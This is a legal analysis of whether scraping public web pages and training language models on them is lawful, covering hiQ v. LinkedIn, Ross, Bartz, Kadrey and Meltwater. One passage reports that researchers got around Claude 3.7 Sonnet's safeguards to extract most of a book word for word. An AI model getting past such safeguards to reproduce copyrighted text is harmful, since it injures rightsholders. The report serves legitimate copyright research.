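Scholars separated these questions before the Ninth Circuit issued its 2022 opinion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose AI models, treated the developer's ability to scrape as one legal issue, which would depend on terms of service and the CFAA, and copyright in the collected works and privacy law as two others. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) said that *hiQ* had lowered the legal risk of scraping in the United States,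 but it also handled copyright and personal data separately. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) stated that "[m]erely scraping publicly accessible data does not exempt developers from copyright obligations."

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright along the chain from training data to finished AI product, explains why the legality of scraping data and the legality of training on it are separate questions. Laws on access, such as the CFAA and trespass, typically apply only to the party that does the scraping, while copyright also applies to later users because "only copyright runs with the data itself".

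*hiQ* therefore does not help a developer that takes the news article from Common Crawl, and the newspaper's copyright claim against the developer is as strong as it would have been without the ruling. The study's "only" is slightly too strong, since some privacy laws also apply to whoever holds the data, but the point holds for the article.

Some support for the access-only reading comes from organizations that had reason to prefer a broader one. Farella Braun + Martel, hiQ's former law firm, told readers that sites could still sue scrapers for breach of contract and copyright infringement. In EFF's announcement of the 2022 ruling, *Scraping Public Websites (Still) Isn't a Crime, Court of Appeals Declares*, Crocker (2022) claimed only that the CFAA "likely does not bar" scraping a public website against its owner's wishes. EFF thus reads *hiQ* much as the scholars do, but it goes further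 than they do on fair use.

Publishers have also mostly left the ruling alone. News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for more than 2,200 publishers, filed a brief on Amazon's side in the Perplexity case and complained about the "unauthorized reuse of publisher content for commercial AI purposes". Yet it asked the court to decide only what it called "a critical, but narrow, question", about the password-protected parts of websites. It did not cite *hiQ* or ask the court to protect openly readable articles under the CFAA. This may mean publishers do not expect the statute to protect those articles, although the case was about customers' Amazon accounts, so they had little reason to raise the issue.

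On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against Perplexity because the user, not the company, had accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the judges limited their holding to "access" under the CFAA and declined to say whether other claims, such as torts, might succeed. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

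The access-only reading assumes that the answer to each legal question doesn't depend on the answers to the others. This is true of most of the questions but perhaps not all. Courts may consider how a developer obtained its copies when they judge fair use, and federal copyright law can displace some contract claims.

Under this reading, the legal risk that remains after the hacking question is resolved also depends on the data. A developer that collects job titles has mainly contract and privacy law to worry about, but one that collects news articles still faces most of its legal risk.

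### The weak-precedent reading

LinkedIn has treated the ruling as temporary. Its spokesman, Greg Snapper, said of the 2022 opinion, "This is a preliminary ruling and the case is far from over." LinkedIn had taken a similar position with 3taps, a company that wrote to it after Judge Chen granted the injunction in 2017 to say that it also intended to scrape public data. LinkedIn replied that it was not considering legal action, but that any further access by 3taps would be "without LinkedIn's or its members' authorization". The injunction protected only hiQ, so 3taps sued for a declaration of its own. Proskauer's *Data Scraper's Declaratory Action Seeking Green Light to Scrape LinkedIn* (2022) reported that the lawsuit had survived a motion to dismiss, five years after the injunction.

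The contract ruling of November 2022 gave LinkedIn a second argument. Sarah Wight, a senior LinkedIn lawyer, said the court had found that the User Agreement "unambiguously prohibits scraping and the unauthorized use of scraped data", and that LinkedIn could proceed with its CFAA claim against hiQ (Social Media Today). Both statements were accurate but incomplete. Judge Chen had left hiQ's liability for the scraping for trial and had not held that the scraping was hacking.

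By October 2025, Wight was saying that LinkedIn had filed numerous lawsuits against scrapers, "every one of them resulting in a judgment prohibiting scraping" (DIGIT). That record carries less legal weight than the quote suggests. One defendant, Proxycurl, shut down in July 2025 instead of fighting. Another, ProAPIs, agreed in September 2026 to a court order requiring it to stop scraping and delete the data (Smalley, 2026, *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data*). LinkedIn had accused both companies of creating fake accounts on a large scale, so the cases tell us little about scraping pages that anyone can open. Bloomberg Government noted that quick settlements have spared LinkedIn from arguing the harder questions.

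In a statement on the ProAPIs order, Wight told members "Your profile is yours" and said an outside company should not use it in ways they never agreed to. The Ninth Circuit had used much the same premise to reason that LinkedIn should not control who collects the data. Wight's argument has some force as a claim about members' privacy, although LinkedIn's own privacy policy allows it to train AI models on personal data from profiles. The argument has no obvious connection to whether a visitor broke into a computer.

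The strongest support for the weak-precedent reading is that the ruling binds only courts in the Ninth Circuit. Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Provides Path Forward for Web Scraping of Public Data* (2022) contrasted the court's narrow view of the CFAA with that of other circuits. Site owners also sue outside the Ninth Circuit. EFF's access brief lists CFAA cases that Southwest Airlines brought against a fare-search company in Texas and that Ryanair brought against Booking.com in Delaware.

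The reply to LinkedIn is that neither the contract ruling nor the agreed judgment, which set no precedent, undid the reasoning on hacking. Farella Braun + Martel added that LinkedIn had not asked for summary judgment on a CFAA claim of its own.

Other lawyers and courts have continued to rely on the opinion. In June 2022, a federal trial court in San Francisco cited it in a case between Meta and the data company BrandTotal, holding that scraping publicly available data did not violate the CFAA. Johnston (2022), in *The Ninth Circuit Rejects (Again) LinkedIn’s Attempt to Prevent Web-Scraping*, wrote that the ruling had "likely dealt the final death blow" to CFAA claims over public-facing pages. In August 2026, Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* still described it as the Ninth Circuit's holding, and left out the word "likely".

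The weak-precedent reading relies on the ruling being provisional and on hiQ's contract loss. Only the first supports it, since a court with a full trial record could reach a different result. The contract loss gives no reason to expect one, because a company can break a promise not to scrape a page without hacking into anything. Even if LinkedIn were right on both points, that would mean only that scraping might be hacking, and whether training infringes copyright would be as uncertain as before.

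### The questions that divide them

*Does lawful access make the copying lawful, or at least help?* None of the lawyers and scholars above argues that opening a page licenses a developer to copy it. The open question is whether a lawful visit strengthens a fair use defense. EFF argues that courts should not consider where a developer's copies came from, because fair use "is not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". But if pirated sources do not count against a developer, careful collection from open pages should not count in its favor, and *hiQ* becomes irrelevant to the copyright argument. The writers suing in that case want courts to deny the defense to developers who did not license or lawfully acquire every copy. Under their rule *hiQ* might matter, although a court would still have to decide whether opening a page lawfully is the same as acquiring a copy lawfully.

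*When does a page stop being public?* A page that requires a login is clearly not public. EFF adds that an open page does not become protected just because a visitor has logged in. Publishers also use paywalls, robots.txt files and commercial bot detection. Bot detection is the hardest of these to classify because it blocks crawlers but leaves the page open to people. The question matters more as sites restrict access. Social Media Today observed in 2022 that most social apps had already limited what visitors can see without logging in, which leaves fewer pages for *hiQ* to cover.

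*Can terms of service bar scraping of public pages?* Bright Data, a large scraping company, closed its Meta accounts and renounced its agreements with Meta before Meta sued it. McCarthy noticed that Meta's terms gave users no clear way to end the contract. Reese raised the same issue about LinkedIn's account holders: "Do the terms of service kind of tie your hands for all time?" If they do, a developer whose company once opened an account could be in breach of contract for scraping pages that anyone can read.

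The hiQ ruling binds only courts within the Ninth Circuit, and it concerns only the party that did the scraping. Both limits exclude a developer in Texas who trains a model on an archive someone else scraped.

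## Whether copying public pages to train a model is fair use

A developer that collects news articles from open pages probably faces little risk under the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit, but it has still copied every article in full. Copyright protects nearly all of that text, and few of the owners have licensed it. Most disputes over training on web text therefore depend on whether the copying is fair use.

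*hiQ* cannot settle whether copying public pages to train a model is fair use. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which governs access to computers, and had no copyright claim before it. The burden of proof also differs, since hiQ kept its preliminary injunction by raising "serious questions" about the merits, while a developer that pleads fair use has to prove the defense.

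If a developer fails to prove fair use, an owner who registered the copyright in time can claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, without proving any loss. Most people who post on forums or write blogs never register their copyrights, and American authors generally cannot sue until they do, so the risk comes mainly from publishers and professional authors.

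This debate relies mostly on four recent rulings. Two concern language models trained on books, one concerns a legal search engine, and one involves no AI training. None concerns pages scraped from the open web, so applying them to the news article requires some inference.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service that puts short summaries called headnotes above the judicial opinions in its database. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Westlaw's editors write the headnotes. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a rival search engine that took a legal question in plain English and returned relevant passages from about ten million opinions, without generating any text of its own.

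Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, described how Ross trained its program. Ross hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many questions on Westlaw headnotes because the headnotes gave them "an easy way" to frame a question, and the passages they labeled great were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The program learned from these examples which passages answer which questions.

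In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely left infringement and fair use to a jury, but he postponed the trial shortly before it was due to start in August 2024. Bibas (2025) instead held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its fair use defense failed as a matter of law.

Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the opinions to be original. Judge Bibas compared an editor to a sculptor, who creates by choosing what to cut from a block of marble. The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, agreed on September 29, 2026 that the headnotes were original. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), editors had to decide which legal issue to cover, what facts and reasoning to include, and how to state the point concisely.

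Authors Alliance criticized the panel for getting the merger doctrine wrong in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea, because protecting the words would in effect protect the idea. The doctrine could plausibly cover a one-sentence statement of a legal rule, as well as much factual web text, such as sports results or product specifications written as short sentences. It is much less likely to cover a whole news article, because a reporter has many ways to tell a story.

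The two courts reached the same result on fair use for slightly different reasons. Judge Bibas decided the second and third factors in Ross's favor because the headnotes were not very creative and Ross never showed them to its users. He gave the most weight to the fourth factor, market harm (quoted in Sookman, 2025). He identified two markets that Ross could harm, the one for legal research services and a potential one for data to train legal AI.

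The Third Circuit's analysis depended on the purpose of Ross's use. Ross argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross had used them only in training. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's account of the opinion, reports that the judges accepted this as arguably a slight difference. But they called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law and Ross used them to build a product that does the same.

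Ross relied on two groups of precedents. In the Google Books litigation, courts found it fair for Google to scan whole libraries to build a search tool. But that tool served a different purpose from reading and could send people to buy the books, while Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. In the other group, software companies had to copy code to reach the unprotected functional parts of a program or to make programs work together. Ross didn't need to copy, because it could have written its questions from the free opinions, and the judges wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

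They gave Ross a slight advantage on the second factor, since the headnotes were published and largely factual, but disagreed with Judge Bibas on the third. Ross had taken less than a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's headnotes, but that did not help it, because each headnote counts as a complete work and Ross had not needed any of them. The fourth factor also favored Thomson Reuters, because Ross had advertised its service in direct comparison with Westlaw and some law firms had switched.

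The panel called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's program was not generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* nevertheless reported that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately in pending AI lawsuits. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), published by the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, argues that the analysis is bad for generative AI defendants.

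AI companies had been dismissing the comparison since the trial court's opinion. Within days of that opinion, music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics asked to bring it to their judge's attention, and Anthropic called it "irrelevant" to generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Fair-Use Ruling Lays First Marker as OpenAI, Meta Cases Loom*. That response was too dismissive because, although a language model that writes new text differs from a search engine in ways that matter to the first factor, the Third Circuit's method of looking past training to the finished product's purpose works for language models too. A company that trains a model on a newspaper's archive to sell daily news summaries would have much the same trouble as Ross, while one that trains a general assistant on the same archive could argue that it serves a wider purpose.

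Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reported.

### The same court's ruling on building codes

Five months before it ruled against Ross, the Third Circuit accepted a fair use defense from a company that copied far more of each work. UpCodes runs a website where people can read building codes for free. Many of these codes incorporate technical standards from private organizations such as the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM). When a government adopts such a standard, it becomes part of the law. ASTM sued UpCodes for posting its standards and asked for a preliminary injunction. The trial court refused, and the Third Circuit affirmed on April 7, 2026.

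According to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, the trial court reasoned that UpCodes published the standards to give the public access to the law, a transformative purpose even though the company also wanted to make money. The court considered the standards, as incorporated into law, mainly factual. UpCodes had copied them whole, but the law had also incorporated them whole. The court found the evidence on market harm equivocal at best. According to the law firm Reed Smith, UpCodes posted only versions that governments had adopted, usually not the latest editions, so ASTM could still sell its newest work.

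In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit itself raised *UpCodes*, ordering both sides to explain what effect it had on the appeal. A transcript filed with the Third Circuit (2026) shows that Ross's lawyer opened the June argument by asking for summary reversal based on *UpCodes*.

Before the decision, the law firm Sterne Kessler noted that UpCodes had a distinct purpose and that nobody had proved market harm. Ross, by contrast, had the same customers and purpose as Westlaw. The rulings also come from different stages of a lawsuit. The court in the ASTM case decided only that ASTM had not shown it was likely to win, a provisional finding much like the one in *hiQ*, whereas the Ross panel decided the fair use defense on undisputed evidence.

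UpCodes copied the standards because they were law, which people have to obey and therefore need to read. That purpose, rather than public access to the standards, made the copying fair, so *UpCodes* is less help to a developer that scrapes news articles, which are not law. A developer that scrapes statutes, court opinions or adopted building codes has a good argument under *UpCodes*, and it does not need fair use at all for statutes and opinions.

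### Two rulings on language models

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other that training a language model on books was fair use, but they disagreed sharply about why.

The first lawsuit was *Bartz v. Anthropic*. According to IP Update, a legal newsletter, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It then used selected books to train its Claude models. On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled on the training separately from the building of the library. He found that the training was fair use but refused to find the same for the pirated library, which the next section covers.

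Judge Alsup considered the training highly transformative, since Anthropic had copied the books to build a system that produces different text. He compared the model to a person who reads widely and then writes something new. The second factor counted against Anthropic because the books were expressive. On the third, he accepted that Anthropic had needed to copy entire books because training requires so much text. He stressed that the relevant amount was how much of the books reached the public.

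The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, and Anthropic had placed filters between the model and its users. Judge Alsup relied on both points. PYMNTS's *In Win for AI Companies, Court Finds AI Training Is Fair Use* (2025) reported that the holding applies only if training does not lead the model to produce exact copies. Anthropic agreed to settle later in 2025, before any appeals court had reviewed the training ruling.

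In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. June 25, 2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors who had sued over the training of its Llama models. He agreed with Judge Alsup that there was "no disputing" that the training was transformative. He decided the second factor for the plaintiffs and the third for Meta. But he considered the fourth factor the most important and thought Judge Alsup had paid it too little attention.

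He considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book:

1. The model might reproduce the book. The evidence showed that Llama could not be made to produce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, so this theory failed.
2. The author might lose a fee for licensing the book as training data. Judge Chhabria rejected this theory as circular, because any copier who wins on fair use avoids a fee, and counting that fee as harm would decide the fourth factor for the owner every time.
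3. The model might produce so many competing works that people buy fewer of the originals. Judge Chhabria called this market dilution and thought it could often succeed.

The third theory can apply even if the model's output copies nothing. Judge Chhabria gave the example of a model trained on biographies, which could generate endless biographies of its own. These might not affect sales of the most celebrated biography of Lyndon Johnson, but they would probably reduce sales of lesser-known ones. He thought magazine articles faced a similar risk, especially if the generated versions were free. He wrote that models could produce such works with "a miniscule fraction of the time and creativity" that people need. His discussion of magazines is the closest either ruling comes to addressing ordinary web text.

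The thirteen authors had barely argued dilution and offered no meaningful evidence of it, while Meta had an expert analysis that found no effect on sales of their books. Farella Braun + Martel's *Growing Momentum for AI's Fair Use Defense* recounts that Judge Chhabria said he "had no choice" but to rule for Meta. The law firm McDermott pointed out that he limited the decision. It binds only those thirteen plaintiffs, and he wrote that it did not mean Meta's training was lawful, only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and had not built the right record. A separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them remained open. In 2026 the authors asked to appeal.

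The rulings compare as follows. "Favors" means that the factor favored the party that did the copying.

| Ruling | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount copied | Market harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross*, trial court, 2025 | Against | Favors | Favors | Against | Not fair |
| *Ross*, Third Circuit, 2026 | Against | Slightly favors | Against | Against | Not fair |
| *UpCodes*, Third Circuit, 2026 | Favors | Favors | Favors | Not shown | Probably fair |
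| *Bartz*, training only, 2025 | Favors | Against | Favors | Favors | Fair |
| *Kadrey*, 2025 | Favors | Against | Favors | Favors, for lack of evidence | Fair on that record |

The first and fourth fair use factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market, decided every case. The nature of the copied work counted for little. Ross lost even though it copied the least creative material, and Anthropic and Meta won even though they copied novels.

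### What the judges disagree about

In 2023, in a dispute over Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, the Supreme Court held that a use is less likely to be fair if it shares the purpose of the original and is commercial. How generally a judge describes the purpose therefore matters a great deal. Training a language model looks very different from reading a novel if the judge compares the acts, but a chatbot that recounts yesterday's election looks rather similar to a newspaper article about it if the judge compares what people use them for.

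Whether copying a news article to train a model is fair use probably depends on the product. A model that corrects grammar or writes software does not compete with the newspaper, but the same model might if it had a news feature. Developers rarely train a separate model for each feature, though, and no ruling so far has explained how fair use applies when one training run serves several purposes, some of which compete with the source.

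Judges also disagree about whether lost licensing fees count as market harm. Judge Bibas wrote that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data that way itself. Matthew Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a law professor's commentary, criticized the opinion for barely engaging with the relevant case law but conceded that the finding on market harm might not be unreasonable, since Ross set out to compete. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees.

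The circularity argument is logically sound, but it weakens as publishers sign licensing deals. The Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp have all licensed news content to OpenAI. The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal courts in New York, held in a 1994 case about photocopied journal articles that lost license fees count as market harm where the licensing market is traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. A newspaper that sues in Manhattan can therefore rely on its own licensing contracts, which two San Francisco judges would not have allowed, but a forum user or blogger has no such market to cite.

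Judge Alsup dismissed the dilution theory. He said the authors' complaint was no different from objecting that schools teach children to write well, which also produces competing works, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. Judge Chhabria replied that teaching children to write is nothing like a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. The statute can be read either way. It refers to the effect of the use on the potential market for the work and does not require that the harm come from copies, but courts had not previously found market harm from competing works that took no protected expression. The EFF brief described in the previous section defends Judge Alsup's position.

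Even if courts accept the theory, an individual publisher might struggle to prove it. It would have to show that readers left because of the model rather than social media, search engines or free rivals, and perhaps also that its own articles helped the model compete. This would be even harder for the owner of a small website.

### Memorization and copies in the weights

*Bartz* and *Kadrey* both relied on the absence of substantial copying in the models' output. That premise fails if a model can reproduce a work. The model's weights may also count as copies of whatever it has memorized, and a court that found infringement could then consider ordering the model destroyed.

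In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how likely models are to reproduce passages from books word for word. They used models whose weights anyone can download, so they could read the probability a model assigns to each token instead of prompting it repeatedly. They split books into 100-token passages, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

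The chance that a model will reproduce a 50-token passage word for word is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token. For that chance to be better than even, the model must assign each correct token a probability of nearly 99 percent on average (0.986 multiplied by itself 50 times is about one half). A model that had learned only the author's style would be far below that, because natural prose allows too many plausible next words.

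Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B met the better-than-even standard for 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book, compared with about 4 percent for a similar-sized Llama model from 2023. Llama 3.1 70B met the standard for 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. In a later version of the study, it generated nearly the entire Harry Potter book from just the first few tokens of the first chapter.

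This explains how Judge Chhabria could find that Llama barely reproduced the plaintiffs' books even though the same family of models had memorized most of a famous book. It also complicates class actions, because one plaintiff's claim has to resemble the others'. Cooper and colleagues concluded that their results did not clearly favor either side in the lawsuits.

Judge Alsup relied on Anthropic's filters, and users of commercial models normally see only filtered output. *Extracting books from production language models*, published by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues in January 2026, tested four commercial systems by asking each to continue a book's opening and then to keep going. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 77 and 70 percent of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, with no attempt to get around their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first but produced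 almost 96 percent after the researchers got around its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after 4 percent. The filters therefore varied considerably in strength, but few ordinary users would go to this trouble, and courts may give less weight to copies that only a determined researcher can extract.

Repetition in the training data is one of the main causes of memorization. A typical web page appears once or a few times in a crawl, so a model is unlikely to retain much of it. Like Harry Potter, poems, song lyrics, much-quoted columns and wire stories that hundreds of newspapers reprint are more likely to be memorized. Developers have both legal and technical reasons to reduce this risk by removing duplicates before training.

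### Lawsuits over web text

The New York Times raised these issues about web pages when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan in December 2023. The newspaper alleged that its website was the largest proprietary source in a filtered Common Crawl dataset of the kind used for GPT-3, and the third largest overall after Wikipedia and a database of patents. It attached 100 examples in which GPT-4, given the opening of an article, continued with long passages nearly word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results and had used deceptive prompts that normal users would not.

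The newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI differs from *Kadrey* in most of the ways that mattered to Judge Chhabria. The newspaper alleges that the models reproduce its text, it can point to licensing deals, and it has a product that a chatbot might replace. Its articles are more factual than novels, which helps OpenAI a little. The court is in the Second Circuit, so neither the Third Circuit's ruling in *Ross* nor the two San Francisco decisions bind it. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, even in the same court, as *Bartz* and *Kadrey* showed. A ruling from the federal appeals court covering New York or California would carry much more weight, because most of the large AI lawsuits are in those two states.

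The technology news site The Decoder noted that Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* left open whether mass scraping of online content is a lawful way to obtain training data.

### Congress and the executive branch

Congress could change the rule. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025, would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without express prior consent. It would matter little whether the page was public. The bill would cover news articles, as well as job titles on a public profile if the titles can be linked to a person.

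Two other Senate bills deal with disclosure. The TRAIN Act, from Senator Peter Welch, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer to find out whether it had trained on their works, and courts could presume copying if the developer refused to comply. The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, would require developers to notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model. Both would make lawsuits easier to bring, since owners of web pages often cannot tell whether a developer copied their pages, but neither would decide whether training is fair use. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

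The Trump administration favors developers. In July 2025 President Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from. In its legislative recommendations of March 2026, the White House said that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, but it acknowledged that others disagree and supported leaving the issue to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider ways for copyright owners to negotiate licenses collectively.

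Such positions do not bind judges, but litigants cite them. While its appeal was pending, Ross told the Third Circuit about a Justice Department statement. Thomson Reuters responded in September 2026 that the statement did not support the fair use defense, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The panel ruled against Ross less than three weeks later.

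## Whether lawful access to a page counts in the copyright analysis

*hiQ* could help a developer in a copyright case only indirectly, on the question of how it obtained its copies. If a judge thinks that training on stolen copies weakens a fair use defense, a developer that scraped a newspaper's own publicly accessible page could cite *hiQ* to show that it didn't break into the site.

The argument is plausible, but judges disagree about how much the source of a copy matters. One has held that it matters a great deal, and another that it barely mattered. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater*, the best-known case about scraped news pages, the scraper lost even though most of the sites it copied from were free to read.

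### Bought books and pirated books

Judge Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (N.D. Cal. 2025) treats training as fair use but deals separately with the books that Anthropic kept in storage. Anthropic had built a permanent "research library" from which engineers picked sets of books for training, and it argued that the library was only a step toward training. Judge Alsup thought that keeping a general-purpose library was a separate use that needed its own justification. Anthropic never trained on some of the books, and it kept others after deciding not to train on them again.

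Anthropic built the library from pirated and purchased books. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded the pirated copies, including at least five million from LibGen and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. It could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". By 2024 the company had grown wary of pirated books for legal reasons and hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project. He sent an email or two to major publishers about licenses, let the conversations lapse, and then had his team buy millions of printed books.

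Judge Alsup allowed Anthropic's scans of the printed books it had bought. Anthropic was entitled to keep those books, and it destroyed each printed copy as it made the digital one, so the number of copies did not rise. It also did not share the files outside the company. Alsup considered saving space and making the text searchable a transformative purpose, though a narrower one than training.

Judge Alsup found that all four fair use factors weighed against the pirated copies. Anthropic had no right to hold them, and each download displaced demand for a book "copy for copy". He sent that part of the case to trial and said that buying a book later would not excuse the earlier theft, though it might affect the damages.

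He also doubted that any defendant could justify taking from a pirate site a copy that it "could have purchased or otherwise accessed lawfully", even if it trained on the copy immediately and then deleted it. Other judges can treat this point as an aside, because Anthropic had kept its copies and he did not need the point to decide the case. Still, the phrase "otherwise accessed lawfully" is the best support in *Bartz* for the argument from *hiQ*, since visiting an open page seems to be a form of lawful access.

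Judge Alsup said he was not punishing Anthropic for bad faith. He read recent Supreme Court decisions to mean that a copier's use of a work matters, not the copier's state of mind. If he is right, a scraper's good faith should not help it either.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge Alsup did not rule on web pages. He noted that Anthropic might have copied passages from the plaintiffs' books while collecting book reviews and blog posts, but neither side had raised the issue. He also said the case did not concern texts that Anthropic could not have bought, a category that includes much of the web.

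### The settlement

The two sides signed a preliminary agreement in August 2025, before any trial. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had since taken over the case, approved the deal on July 20, 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic is to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work for 482,460 works before fees and costs, four times the statutory minimum per work. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* reports that lawyers on both sides called it the largest copyright recovery in US history, and notes that the deal sets no precedent.

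The settlement covers only books in the two pirate collections whose owners had registered the copyright in time. Few owners of web text register in time. The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying and training, but kept any claims over Claude's output and over Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025 on.

Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about publishing scams, reported three appeals by early September in its *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Law firms filed two of them over fees, and a class member filed the third, objecting among other things to the exclusion of unregistered books. The blog also reported that 100 authors and publishers who had opted out were suing separately. Those lawsuits could produce the ruling on pirated copies that the settlement prevented.

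### Pirate libraries in *Kadrey* and the Copyright Office's view

Meta also used pirate libraries. It downloaded LibGen and Anna's Archive, a compilation of several such collections, and trained its Llama models on books from them. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, also in the Northern District of California, Judge Chhabria refused to analyze the downloading separately from the training. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) quotes his reasoning that Meta's "ultimate use" was transformative, so the downloading was too. He cited Judge Alsup's order as taking the contrary view.

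The plaintiffs objected that Meta had downloaded the collections more than once and trained on only some of the copies. Judge Chhabria answered that the ultimate purpose of every download was training. The plaintiffs said Meta had used its first copy of LibGen, from October 2022, only to find out whether the books made good training data. He considered that test a reasonable first step.

According to the Copyright Office's summary of the Northern District of California ruling, Judge Chhabria thought that pirate sources were relevant to bad faith and could affect the character of the use, but that they did not "move the needle" in this case. *Copywrong*, a comparison by the law firm MBHB, describes him as combining into one step what Judge Alsup had analyzed as two.

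The facts explain part of the difference. Anthropic kept a library for any use that might come up, while Judge Chhabria found that Meta's downloads were all for training. But Judge Alsup's aside about copies that a developer uses immediately and then deletes suggests that he would have ruled against Meta too.

McDermott drew an "emerging framework" from the two decisions, in which training is likely fair use if the developer obtained the texts lawfully and there is no concrete evidence of market substitution. That is sensible advice for a developer, but only one of the judges treated lawful acquisition as important. Meta won before Judge Chhabria even though it used pirated books, so a lawful source adds little to the defense under his approach. Under Judge Alsup's, it may spare a developer the kind of claim that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle.

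The Copyright Office took a position between the two rulings in its May 2025 report on AI training, concluding that knowingly using a dataset of pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use without being decisive. The argument from *hiQ* fits this position better than it fits either ruling, because the position covers illegal access as well as piracy. In the Ninth Circuit, a developer could argue that opening a public page is probably not illegal access under the CFAA. The developer might still have to show that it broke no other law in getting the page, such as the ban on bypassing access controls.

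The day after the Office released this pre-publication version, the Trump administration dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, who sued over it.

### *Associated Press v. Meltwater*

More than 1,400 American newspapers own the Associated Press (AP), a news cooperative. The AP earns most of its money by licensing its stories, and many of the websites that carry them let anyone read them for free.

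Meltwater sold a news monitoring service to businesses and government agencies for thousands of dollars a year. Its crawlers scanned about 162,000 news sites a day, most of them free to read. Customers chose search terms and received a report every weekday with each matching article's headline, a link, up to 300 characters of the opening, and usually about 140 characters around the search term.

AP sued Meltwater in New York in 2012 over 33 articles that Meltwater had scraped from roughly 1,200 websites. AP made several copyright claims and accused Meltwater of misappropriating "hot news", but it did not claim that Meltwater had broken into anyone's computer. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc.* (2013), Judge Cote ruled for AP on its main copyright claim without a trial.

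Meltwater did not dispute that it had taken protected text. Its main defense was that it worked like a search engine, and Judge Cote assumed that search engines' copying is transformative because they direct people to the original. But Meltwater's customers had clicked through to the 33 articles only about 0.08 percent of the time, and the company refused to provide broader figures. One employee suggested telling customers that an excerpt "saves you time so you don't have to read the full article". Cote concluded that Meltwater was an online version of a press clipping service, and that its reports replaced the news sites instead of leading readers to them.

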